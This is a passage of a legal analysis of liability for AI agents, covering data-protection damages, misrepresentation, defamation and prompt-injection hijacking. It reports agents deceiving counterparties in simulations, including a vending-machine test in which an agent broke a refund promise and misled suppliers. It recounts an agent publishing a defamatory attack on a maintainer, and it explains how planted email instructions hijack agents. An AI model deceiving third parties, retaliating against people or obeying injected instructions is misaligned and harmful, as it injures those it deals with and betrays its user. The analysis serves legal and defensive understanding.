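To get compensation, Priya has to sue, which she can do in the country where she lives. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, she must prove an infringement, damage and a causal link between them. The Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that an infringement alone isn't enough, but that the damage doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

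The company would first argue that it was only Tom's processor. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or went against the controller's lawful instructions, so Priya would have to rely mainly on poor security. If the court treats the company as a controller of the agent's memory, she can also rely on the unlawful storage of her diagnosis. Either way, the company has to show that its security was appropriate, which won't be easy because simple changes prevented many leaks in the tests.

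A controller escapes liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible for what caused the damage. In *juris* (2024), the Court of Justice held that a company couldn't do this just by blaming an employee who had ignored instructions. The same reasoning should apply when a company blames the unpredictable behaviour of an AI model it uses.

If Priya can show that the email cost her the €2,000 bonus, she can recover it, even though product liability excludes purely financial loss and negligence law often does too. Her distress is harder to value. In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), a bank employee sent a message about a job applicant's salary demands to the wrong person. The Court of Justice held that feelings such as fear and annoyance can count as damage if the claimant proves them and their negative consequences. The German trial court in that case had awarded €1,000, but an appeal court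 overturned the award.

In a 2024 case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for mere loss of control over personal data, after scrapers had used Facebook's contact-import tool to match phone numbers to profiles. A cancer diagnosis sent to a manager is much more serious. If the court in Priya's case awarded €1,500 for distress (again an invented figure), she would receive €3,500 in total.

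If the model developer was also responsible for the same processing, each company would owe Priya the full €3,500, though she could collect it only once. The company that paid could then claim a share from the other. Tom would owe nothing under the GDPR. Priya's legal costs could still exceed the award, so a finding from the regulator would help her settle without a trial.

The result in England would be similar. British legislation expressly allows claims for distress, and the Court of Appeal held in *Farley v Paymaster* (2025) that claims don't have to meet a threshold of seriousness. But Priya would probably need to prove her distress, because the Supreme Court refused in *Lloyd v Google* (2021) to award damages for loss of control alone under the previous Data Protection Act.

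## False statements: agents that mislead counterparties or defame people

When an agent writes something false, a counterparty who relied on the statement can use the law of misrepresentation, and a person whose reputation suffered can sue for defamation. Both cover purely financial loss more readily than ordinary negligence or product liability, but they often depend on what the speaker knew or should have known, which is hard to establish when software generated the statement.

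### What the speaker has to know

| Claim | What the claimant must show about the speaker's mind | Usual remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud | The speaker knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true | Undoing the contract, damages or both |
| Negligent misrepresentation | The speaker should have taken more care to get it right | Undoing the contract, damages or both |
| Innocent misrepresentation | Nothing | Undoing the contract |
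| Defamation | In the US, usually carelessness at least, and knowledge or recklessness if the claimant is a public figure; in England, generally nothing | Damages, and sometimes an order to stop |

Misrepresentation of any kind requires a false statement of fact that led the claimant to make the deal. Calling a car "a great little runner" doesn't qualify because it is sales talk rather than a statement of fact.

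American courts usually allow negligence claims over false information only against people who gave it in the course of business or had a financial interest in the transaction, as a private seller does. Some states limit the buyer to claims under the contract instead. England's Misrepresentation Act 1967 is harder on sellers. Once the buyer shows that the seller's false statement led them to enter the contract, the seller must pay damages unless they prove that they reasonably believed it.

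### A used car with a repaired crash

Suppose Leo has a personal agent sell his car from his messaging account. Nadia asks whether the car has had any accidents, and the agent replies that it has had none. She pays $10,000. In fact the car once crashed and a garage repaired it, so it is worth only $7,000. With a clean history it would have been worth $10,500. (All figures are invented.)

If Leo told the agent to deny any accident, he committed fraud, just as if he had typed the message himself. Nadia can return the car and get her money back, or keep it and claim damages from him. Most American states would award her $3,500, the difference in value between the car Leo described and the one she got. English courts would start from the $3,000 she overpaid and add her other direct losses.

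Now suppose Leo knew about the crash but told the agent only to get a good price. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the owner of a bungalow knew about its structural problems, but the estate agent who recommended it to the buyer did not. The English Court of Appeal refused to find fraud by combining the owner's knowledge with the estate agent's words. The owner would have been liable if he had deliberately kept the estate agent ignorant so that buyers would hear something false.

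Leo is in a similar position if he never saw the message. Nadia's best argument for damages is then that he was careless, since he could have told the agent about the crash in one sentence. In England, the 1967 Act would give him no defence, because he can't have believed something he knew was untrue. If he read the message before Nadia paid and kept quiet, he committed fraud by letting her rely on a statement he knew was false. Nadia can return the car in either case.

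In the last version, the previous owner hid the crash from Leo, who honestly thinks the car has a clean history. Nadia can usually still return the car if she acts promptly. In *Salt v Stratstone* (2015), the English Court of Appeal let a man return a Cadillac that a dealer had sold him as brand new, although it was two years old and had been in a collision.

If Nadia would rather keep the car, the result depends on the country. In the US, a seller's factual statement about goods can become a warranty, a promise that forms part of the contract, even if the seller didn't mean to promise anything. This rule covers private sellers, so Leo would owe $3,500 unless a final written contract left the statement out. English courts are less likely to treat a private seller's statement as a promise. In *Oscar Chess v Williams* (1957), a man sold a 1939 Morris as a 1948 model, which he honestly believed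 it was because someone had altered its logbook. The Court of Appeal held that he hadn't promised the date was right. Leo might therefore owe no damages in England, although a court could make him pay compensation instead of taking the car back.

The case is harder if the previous owner had emailed Leo the repair invoice, and Leo's agent processed it but Leo never opened it. If a human assistant handling the sale had read the invoice, the law would usually treat Leo as knowing its contents. The law has no settled rule for text that only software has processed. It would be odd if Leo could avoid being treated as knowing the contents by replacing the assistant with a program that reads all his mail.

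In all three versions, Nadia's claim is against Leo. The agent's supplier told her nothing about the car on its own behalf, so she would struggle to show that it owed her a duty. Her chances would be better if the supplier also ran the marketplace and its own software had written the listing.

### What changes when the speaker is software

A principal is generally liable for false statements that a legal agent makes with apparent authority, even if the principal didn't know about them. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith* (1912), a solicitors' clerk tricked a widow into signing her cottages over to him. The House of Lords held the firm liable, although the clerk had acted only for his own benefit. If Leo had hired an assistant who knew about the crash and lied, Leo would be liable for the assistant's fraud, and Nadia could also sue the assistant.

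When the speaker is software, there is no such fraud to attribute to Leo, so the court considers his own state of mind, and he may have been only careless or ignorant. Nadia has no second defendant to sue and can't recover punitive damages, but she keeps the remedies that don't depend on anyone's state of mind.

That is a small loss in an American car sale. It matters more when the lie isn't about the goods. Suppose the agent invents a rival offer, and Nadia pays $800 more because of it. The car is as described, so no warranty helps her. She could probably undo the sale, but to keep the car and recover the $800, she would need to show that Leo was at least careless.

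### Air Canada's chatbot and Quoine's exchange

The best-known ruling on a false statement by an AI system is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to another page of the site, which said the airline didn't give the discount after travel.

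The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers didn't have to check one part of the website against another. It also rejected what it took to be the airline's argument, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) sees the ruling as a potential precedent for holding companies to a duty of care over their chatbots, though the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

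In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore case about cryptocurrency trades at 250 times the market rate, the court had to decide whose knowledge mattered when software made the trades. A fault cut off the supply of outside prices to Quoine's exchange, and its software sold customers' holdings to B2C2's trading program at 10 bitcoin per ether, a fallback price that B2C2's programmer had set in advance. Quoine reversed the trades the next day and argued that they were a mistake. The majority asked whether the programmer had set that price knowing that only a mistaken trader would accept it. They found that he hadn't, so Quoine had broken its contract by reversing the trades. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, and he concluded that such a trader would have recognised the error at once.

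These approaches would lead to different results for Leo. Under *Moffatt*, the message is his statement and the main issue is whether he took care. The *Quoine* majority's approach doesn't help much, because no programmer had heard of his car. Lord Mance's approach could be adapted by asking what an honest person with Leo's information would have realised on seeing the message. That would help Nadia if Leo knew about the crash, because he would have recognised the lie.

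Both rulings concerned companies that ran their own systems for business. Air Canada owed a duty to its customer as a service provider, and it could test the chatbot against its own fare rules. B2C2 employed the person who wrote its program. A private user usually can't inspect the agent, and many consumer-protection laws apply only to traders. But Leo knows more about his car than any supplier does, so he is best placed to prevent false statements about it.

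### Experiments on agents that sell and negotiate

Most evidence that agents deceive people for someone else's benefit comes from simulations. *AI-LieDar* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested six language models in conversations with simulated people, where telling the truth would conflict with the model's goal. In some scenarios, the model had to sell a product it had been told was flawed. All six models were truthful less than half the time, and instructing them to be truthful didn't stop the lying completely.

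That figure overstates the rate of misrepresentation in the legal sense, because the study also counted evasive answers as untruthful. A private seller usually doesn't have to volunteer a car's defects, so an agent that changes the subject may have done nothing unlawful. The models tested in the study are also old.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competition makes the problem worse. The researchers trained two small models to write sales pitches that would appeal to simulated customers. Sales rose by 6.3%, and deceptive marketing rose by 14.0% even though the models were instructed to stick to the facts. A supplier that trains agents on completed sales could therefore make them less honest without intending to.

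In February 2026, Andon Labs, which tests agents in simulated businesses, reported a more recent example involving Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the gym case. The company had told the model to run a vending machine for a simulated year and do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. It also promised suppliers exclusivity to get lower prices while buying from their competitors. This was one test with an unusually aggressive instruction, so it doesn't show how often agents mislead people, but a user might naturally give a personal agent a similar goal, such as "get the best price you can".

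The way developers define honesty may be one cause of false statements to third parties. Riedl and Desai describe a widely used standard under which a model should give accurate information and not mislead the user. They argue that computer scientists have paid too little attention to third parties, who are central to agency law. An agent could meet a standard that protects only its user while lying to everyone else it deals with.

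### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make the library's code run faster. Shambaugh closed the request because the project required a human to be involved in new contributions, and because he had written up the task to give beginners practice. He explains in a follow-up post that the maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth making.

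The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published about Shambaugh. According to Willison, its comment read "Judge the code, not the coder." The post ran to about 1,100 words and, by Shambaugh's account, contained obvious factual errors. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh, and it later withdrew the article.

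The agent's operator came forward anonymously several days later, in a statement that Shambaugh reproduces in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator described the project as "a social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did.

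The operator had told the agent to blog often about its work, and usually answered its reports about comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator wrote only "you should act more professional". The Decoder reports that the operator apologised, but Shambaugh called the apology half-hearted. The operator didn't explain in the statement why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

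The operator also published the agent's personality file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to back down, not to let humans "bully or intimidate" it, and not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh found no sign of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

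Nobody has independently confirmed the operator's account, and the operator had an obvious reason to play down any involvement. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human pretended to be an AI. The evidence for the most likely version includes 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them.

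### Whether Shambaugh could sue

Defamation requires a false statement of fact about an identifiable person that harms their reputation and reaches someone else. Words like "prejudice" and "gatekeeping" are mostly opinion, which American law protects. Shambaugh's claim would have to be based on the invented facts that made readers think worse of him.

Liability would also depend on the operator's state of mind. An American court would probably treat Shambaugh as a private person, because a defendant can't turn someone into a public figure by attacking them. He would then need to show that the operator was careless. That looks fairly easy, because the operator, by their own account, told an agent with a combative personality to publish without review and answer critics without asking.

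If the court considered Shambaugh a public figure in the debate over AI-written code, he would have to prove that the operator knew the post was false or seriously doubted it. An operator who didn't read the post could hardly have known it was false when it appeared. Leaving it online after the complaints would hurt the operator's case more, because American courts sometimes infer knowledge or recklessness from a refusal to retract. In England, the operator's ignorance would be a much weaker defence, but Shambaugh would have to prove serious harm to his reputation, and much of the publicity was sympathetic to him.

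Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects American websites and their users from liability for information that someone else provides. It would probably protect GitHub, which hosted the agent's blog. It is unlikely to protect the operator, because no other person wrote the post. It doesn't clearly protect AI companies from claims over their models' words, and Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* found no court that had explicitly extended it to such claims.

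Shambaugh's biggest problem would be finding the defendant. He could ask a court to make GitHub disclose what it knows about the account, but American judges usually want evidence that a claim has merit before they order the disclosure of an anonymous speaker's identity. A claim against a model developer would be harder still, because he would first have to find out which company's model wrote the post.

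### Walters v. OpenAI and the Munich ruling

Courts have said more about AI companies' own products. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist realised within 90 minutes that this was false. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost.

Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* gives the court's three grounds for ruling against Walters. A reader who had seen repeated warnings about errors, and knew that ChatGPT invented things, wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was careless, let alone that it knew the answer was false. He also admitted he had suffered no harm. The court refused to call OpenAI careless merely for releasing a model that makes mistakes, because that would amount to strict liability.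 Goldman notes that judging OpenAI by industry practice has a drawback, because a company of its size largely sets that practice.

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich reached the opposite result in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Searches for a publisher's name with the German word for "scam" produced two summaries that confirmed the suspicion and connected the publisher with dubious companies. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the first source listed in both was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

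LG München I (2026) treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they had their own wording and structure, contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, and were generated by a system that only Google could influence. The court issued an injunction with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. German law doesn't require fault for this kind of injunction. Google argued that users could check the links, but the court said that the chance to disprove a statement doesn't normally excuse whoever made it.

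The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the claims and the facts differed. Walters wanted damages over an answer that one sceptical reader saw after repeated warnings. The publishers wanted Google to stop showing people statements that, in the court's view, gave no sign of being unreliable. A similar summary had also appeared eight days after they complained to Google.

Complaints to the company may affect liability in the US too. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation claim against Google proceed. He alleges that Google's AI kept generating false accusations that he had committed serious crimes after his letters reached the company's legal department. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) distinguishes *Walters* because the court in *Walters* had evidence about the warnings and about what OpenAI knew. Starbuck must still prove that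 the people at Google responsible for the statements knew they were false or were reckless about whether they were true.

German law remains unsettled after the Munich ruling. Google has said it will appeal, according to Security Management. Four days after the ruling, in a trademark and unfair-competition case, a Berlin court declined to treat AI summaries as Google's own commercial statements, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026).

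The part of *Walters* about warnings applies least to personal agents. ChatGPT showed its warnings to the person who read the false answer, but a personal agent's supplier shows them to the user, not to the buyer or public blog reader who sees the false statement. Inforrm also suggests that courts may give such warnings less weight as people come to trust AI more.

Under the Munich court's reasoning about control, the likely defendant depends on how the agent is set up. If a company hosts the agent and decides how it writes, a victim could argue that the company is responsible for the words, perhaps together with the user. If someone runs OpenClaw at home, chooses the model and publishes the results on their own site, that person looks much more like the publisher.

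The Munich court also gave little weight to Google's freedom of expression. One of the attacks on the publisher was an opinion, but it was based on invented connections, and PPC Land reports that the court saw it as the product of an algorithm rather than a person's belief. By that reasoning, a German court might order the operator of an agent like MJ Rathbun to remove even an insulting opinion if it was based on made-up facts.

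### Duties to reveal that the speaker is an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system and supplies it under their own name. The requirement also applies to free and open-source systems. It seems to cover an agent that haggles with Nadia by text message, even though she isn't its user.

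The duty applies to the provider, so this rule doesn't require Leo to tell Nadia anything. Article 50 also requires deployers to label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest, but private users like Leo aren't deployers under the Act.

A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. None of the fine would go to Nadia. As LG München I observed, the Act itself only lets an affected person complain to a regulator, though it leaves claims under other laws intact. German law sometimes allows damages for breach of a statute that protects individuals, but it is unsettled whether Article 50 is such a statute.

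California's 2018 bot law applies to anyone who uses a bot, including private users. They break it only if they intend to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. A user who discloses the bot does not violate this law. Leo probably broke it if he told the agent both to lie about the crash and to pose as a human, but he didn't if he simply never thought about disclosure.

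The law gives victims no express right to sue. Someone who lost money could try California's Unfair Competition Law, but that covers business practices, and a person selling one car isn't running a business. Nadia would do better to sue over the false statement about the crash. If the agent had also told her it was human, that would be another misrepresentation, but it would help her only if she could show that she wouldn't have bought the car from an AI.

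MJ Rathbun identified itself as an OpenClaw agent, but that didn't help Shambaugh either, because he needed to know who was running it. Riedl and Desai want developers to build AI agents that identify the person they act for, as agency law encourages human agents to do.

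## Hijacking: when an attacker turns the user's agent on others

A false message from a user's account may also come from an outsider who has taken over the agent. If the victim can't find the attacker, they can sue only the user and the companies, who will say that the attacker deceived them too. Whether the user and the companies have to pay depends on when the law holds people responsible for a crime they failed to prevent.

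### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

A language model receives the user's request, the supplier's rules and any email it opens as a single stream of text. Developers train models to treat the email as material to work on, but the training doesn't always work. The model may then follow an instruction in the email as if the user had given it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

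Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the instructions and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the user, because the same email works on every vulnerable agent that reads it.

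The programmer Simon Willison, quoted by Krebs on Security, warns of a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has no private data, there is little to steal. If it reads only what its user writes, a stranger can't reach it, and if it can't send anything, it can't pass on what it reads. A mail assistant has all three features, because its job is to read strangers' messages and answer them.

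Willison's rule is about data theft. An attacker needs even less to defraud the user's contacts, just a way to make the agent write from a trusted account and someone to write to.

Some hijackers can exploit ordinary security mistakes instead. Jamieson O'Reilly, who founded the security firm DVULN, found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed to the internet. According to Krebs on Security, an outsider could use one to read the agent's login credentials and impersonate its owner to their contacts. A court would blame a user more readily for leaving a control panel exposed than for an unsolicited email that hijacks the agent.

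### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The security company Gray Swan has since built a benchmark from competition attacks that worked on several models. The table gives results for newer models, taken from Anthropic's document and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both published in September.

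| Test and conditions | Model | How often attacks succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts, no special protection against injection | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Nearly the same benchmark, within 15 attempts, OpenAI's safeguards on | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Coding, against an attacker trained on the same tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9%, or 12.8% with an extra check for planted instructions |
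| Web browsing, with attacks devised against an older model | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.6%, or 0% with the strongest safeguards |

Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison failed between 24% and 53% of the time when an attacker had up to 15 attempts. A user who builds their own agent therefore affects how easily the agent can be hijacked when they choose its model.

The coding test was deliberately harsh. Real attackers usually can't practise on the target's own system, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in that test happened after a filter against hacking requests had redirected the task to an older model, so the filter had weakened the defence against hijacking.

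Hijacking can be a serious risk even when few attempts succeed, because attackers can make many attempts with little effort. An attack that works once in a thousand tries would take over about 100 agents if it reached 100,000 mailboxes that agents read.

A victim could also use the figures to help prove causation. In the coding test, the extra check prevented more than three-quarters of the attacks that succeeded without it, so a supplier that left it out would struggle to argue that the attack would probably have worked anyway. But when Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time with or without the check, so leaving it out would have made no difference. Anthropic runs such checks in many of its own products, but people who connect its model to OpenClaw can't assume they get the same protection.

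### An attack that reached thousands of outsiders

In January 2026 an attacker hijacked an AI agent at Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant. Krebs on Security relays the security firm grith.ai's account of the attack. Cline used an AI system to sort bug reports, and anyone with an account on the code-sharing site GitHub could trigger it by filing one. The attacker filed a report whose title contained an instruction to install a piece of software, then exploited several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into Cline's next official update. The update installed OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of computers whose owners had not agreed to it.

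Those owners had chosen Cline's product but had nothing to do with the agent that read the bug report. That agent was a company's, not a personal one, and the planted instruction was only the first step in the attack. Still, a court considering whether Cline was careless would have specific conduct to examine, because Cline let strangers write to an agent that could install software and didn't properly check what they wrote.

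Personal mail can leak in a similar way. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes a flaw in Superhuman's mail assistant. While the assistant was summarising a user's inbox, an untrusted email could manipulate it into sending an attacker the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical information. Superhuman treated the flaw as urgent and fixed it, which would count in its favour if anyone sued.

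### The defence that the attacker did it

A user or company facing a claim over a hijacking would probably argue as follows:

1. The attacker committed the wrong.
2. A deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation between anyone else's earlier carelessness and the harm.
3. So neither the user nor the company is liable.

The attacker's guilt is rarely in doubt. He intended the misuse, so hacking laws that don't cover a careless user would apply to him. California's AB 316 bars defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, but it doesn't rule out the defence that an attacker caused the harm.

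Whether the crime breaks the chain of causation depends on why the defendant's conduct was careless. Under a rule the American Law Institute published in 1965, a crime doesn't excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that crime made the conduct negligent. The English Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in *Stansbie v Troman* (1948). A decorator working alone in a client's house went out for two hours and left the front door unlocked, and a thief took the client's jewellery. The decorator was liable for the loss because the risk of theft was what made leaving the door unlocked careless.

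The decorator had a contract with his victim. Strangers have a harder time recovering damages, as the cases about keys left in vehicles show. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver left a truck in a public alley in Washington, D.C., with the key in the ignition, and a thief ran someone over with it. The truck's owner was liable. But in *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), California's Supreme Court refused to make an ordinary car owner pay for a thief's bad driving. Ten years later, in *Hergenrether v. East*, it upheld liability where workers had left a two-ton truck overnight, unlocked and with its key inside, in an area with many heavy drinkers.

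English and Canadian courts have been more reluctant to impose liability. In *Topp v London Country Bus* (1993), the English Court of Appeal rejected a claim against the bus company after someone stole an unlocked minibus and killed a cyclist. Canada's Supreme Court held in *Rankin's Garage v. J.J.* (2018) that even if a garage should have foreseen theft, it shouldn't necessarily have foreseen that the thief would drive dangerously.

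That distinction helps victims of hijacked agents. A car thief usually wants the car, and any crash is a by-product. Someone who takes over a messaging account very often wants to deceive the people it reaches, so the harm to them is the expected result of the takeover.

Defendants will also find it increasingly hard to call the attack unexpected. Underhill (2026) reported in August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Daniel Rapp of Proofpoint, which sells email security, told TechRepublic for *Scammers Are Targeting AI Agents* that some recent attack emails contained text invisible to human readers, which could include instructions to an AI system.

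Claims under English law face a further obstacle, because people generally have no duty to stop strangers from harming others. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), the House of Lords held that the owners of an empty cinema weren't liable to their neighbours when vandals set fire to it. Lord Goff allowed an exception for someone who creates a source of danger that others can foreseeably set off. An agent that can write to the user's contacts, and sometimes follows strangers' instructions, fits that exception better than the empty cinema did. But the exception comes from cases about physical danger, and a court might not extend it to fraud.

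### When hackers steal data from a company

The closest American parallel is *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), a data security case. Hackers stole the personal and financial details of about 62,000 employees from UPMC, a Pennsylvania hospital group, and used them to file false tax returns. The employees alleged that UPMC had stored the data without adequate protection. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that UPMC owed them a duty of care and that the hackers' crime didn't remove it. The court also let them sue in negligence for purely financial losses, because the duty didn't come from a contract.

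Courts in other states have disagreed on both points. Even in Pennsylvania, an agent's supplier could argue that UPMC required its employees to hand over their data, whereas the user's friends gave the supplier nothing directly. The friends might reply that the supplier still built a product to collect and use their messages.

EU data-protection law makes the company justify its security even after a hack. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), hackers had published the Bulgarian tax agency's data on millions of people. The Court of Justice held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was poor, but that a controller can't escape liability merely because a criminal caused the damage.

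### What a private account holder owes

Unlike companies, most users have no security staff, and few courts have said how carefully a private person must guard an account to protect others. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has considered the question in three settings and reached a different answer in each.

In the first ruling, *Halzband* (2009), a woman had used her husband's eBay account to offer a necklace that the listing compared to Cartier's jewellery. Cartier sued the husband, who said he had known nothing about it. The court held that if he hadn't kept his login details safe from her, it would treat him as though he had made the listing himself. An account identifies the person others are dealing with, so a holder whose carelessness lets someone else use it creates confusion about who is responsible.

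In 2011 the court refused to apply this rule to contracts. Someone had used a woman's eBay account to offer a set of bar furniture, with bidding from €1, and withdrew the listing the next day. She said it was her husband. The highest bidder, who had offered up to €1,000 for furniture he valued at €33,820, sued her for the difference and lost. The court held that storing a password carelessly doesn't bind the account holder to a contract. She would have been bound only if she had authorised the listing, approved it later, knowingly tolerated such use of her account, or given the buyer reason to believe her husband could act for her, which usually requires repeated use over some time.

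In *Sommer unseres Lebens* (2010), somebody shared the song of that name over a man's home Wi-Fi while the man was on holiday. He had not changed the router's default password. The court said that private owners must use the security that was customary when they bought the router. He had to prevent further sharing and faced the cost of the record company's warning letter, but he owed no damages. The court didn't extend *Halzband* to him, because an internet connection doesn't identify a person the way an eBay account does.

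Later law has been more favorable to Wi-Fi owners. In 2016 the same court decided that a woman could keep the long password her router came with, provided that the manufacturer had set a unique one for each device. She wasn't responsible for a weakness in the router because nobody had shown that it was known when she bought it. In 2017 legislators largely replaced claims against Wi-Fi providers with a right to have them block access to particular material, and the court applied the change in *Dead Island* (2018).

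The 2017 reform protects people who provide internet access but not people who let an agent use their email, so *Halzband* could still matter to them. Suppose a hijacked agent sells counterfeit watches from its user's account. A German court could ask whether the user had secured the account properly, even though the attacker never needed the password. The answer would have to depend on the permissions the user gave the agent. By analogy with the router cases, the user would be well placed to avoid liability if they had kept a reputable supplier's default settings, but not if they had switched off the approval step.

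### When a recipient may rely on a real account

Users often learn to spot fraud by checking the sender's address, but that doesn't work if the message really came from a friend's account. Even so, the friend isn't necessarily bound by the message.

Under the US rules on electronic contracts, the recipient must show that the message was the friend's own act. The recipient can argue that the account was password-protected, which suggests that the friend wrote the message. The friend can answer with the agent's log, which may show the planted email and the agent's response to it. The recipient can then argue that the friend started the program and should bear the risk of what it sends. No court seems to have settled that argument.

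The recipient has a better case if the user created apparent authority through their own conduct, for example by paying several invoices that the agent had approved. A plea for an emergency loan does not fit that pattern.

Failing to warn the other side can also shift the loss. In *Bile v. RREMC* (2016), a hacker used a lawyer's email account to redirect a $63,000 settlement payment. The lawyer had learned of an attempted fraud shortly before and hadn't warned the other side, so a federal court in Virginia made his client bear the loss. The blame was less clear in *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), where a hacker used a car dealer's email account to send false payment details to another dealer, which was buying from it and transferred $736,225. A federal appeals court ordered a trial to establish which dealer had been in the better position to prevent the fraud, and said the loss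 could be divided if both had been careless.

In both cases the debt was real, and the parties disputed whether paying a criminal settled it. A recipient who pays because of an invented request has to establish that the user owes them something in the first place.

### A false request for $5,000

Suppose Maya uses a hosted agent that reads and answers her mail. An attacker sends her an email that makes the agent write to her friend Ben from her real account. The message says her card has stopped working abroad, asks him to send $5,000 to a hotel's bank account and promises repayment on Friday. Ben pays, and the money disappears. Maya had kept the default settings, the supplier's defences were good by current standards, and nothing about the message looked odd.

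Ben has a strong fraud claim against the attacker, but he can't find them. Against Maya, he could argue that the message was a request for a loan and that he accepted it by paying. He could point to the personal agent that agreed to pay $700 for a bicycle, which probably bound its user, because he and the bicycle's seller could both see only the messages. But that agent was carrying out its user's task, though badly, while Maya's was following an attacker's instructions. Maya never asked for money and hadn't led Ben to expect her software to ask for it, so she probably has the better argument. In Germany, the 2011 ruling would also support her.

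A negligence claim against Maya or the supplier would fail because both were careful. Ben's bank may not help either, since US federal law on electronic transfers protects customers mainly against payments they didn't authorise, and Ben authorised this one. Since October 2024, UK banks have generally had to reimburse individuals whom fraudsters trick into making domestic transfers, up to £85,000, so a victim there might not need to sue anyone.

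**Maya ignored a warning.** The effect on her liability depends on how specific the warning was. ASD's general advice to have a human approve an agent's actions shows that the risk was known, but millions of people ignore such advice every day. Suppose instead that the supplier told Maya on Monday that a suspicious email had tried to control her agent, and advised her to switch off sending. She dismissed the alert, and Ben paid on Wednesday. She was careless, and the alert had warned her of exactly this attack, so the attacker's crime wouldn't break the chain of causation between her carelessness and Ben's loss.

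Ben's loss is still purely financial, and most courts would want a special reason to hold one friend liable to another for it in negligence. He would have a stronger argument if Maya had seen a false message go out to someone else and told nobody. As in *Bile*, she would have known that people were about to lose money and could have prevented it with one email.

**The supplier knew of the flaw.** Suppose a researcher reported it in March, the supplier had a fix in April, the attack came in May, and the supplier didn't release the fix until June. The supplier can't call the attack unforeseeable, and the unreleased fix is strong evidence of what reasonable care required. In Pennsylvania, Ben could rely on *Dittman*. In many other states, he might lose because courts are reluctant to compensate financial loss. The EU's product liability rules wouldn't help him, because they exclude that kind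 of loss.

Data-protection law might give Ben a claim against the supplier. The agent picked him as a target using his email address and his friendship with Maya, both of which are personal data. If Ben lived in the EU or the UK, the supplier would struggle to defend its security, even as Maya's processor, because it had a fix ready and didn't use it. Ben could then claim the $5,000 as financial damage, although the supplier would argue that he lost the money because of the fraudster's story, not any misuse of his data.

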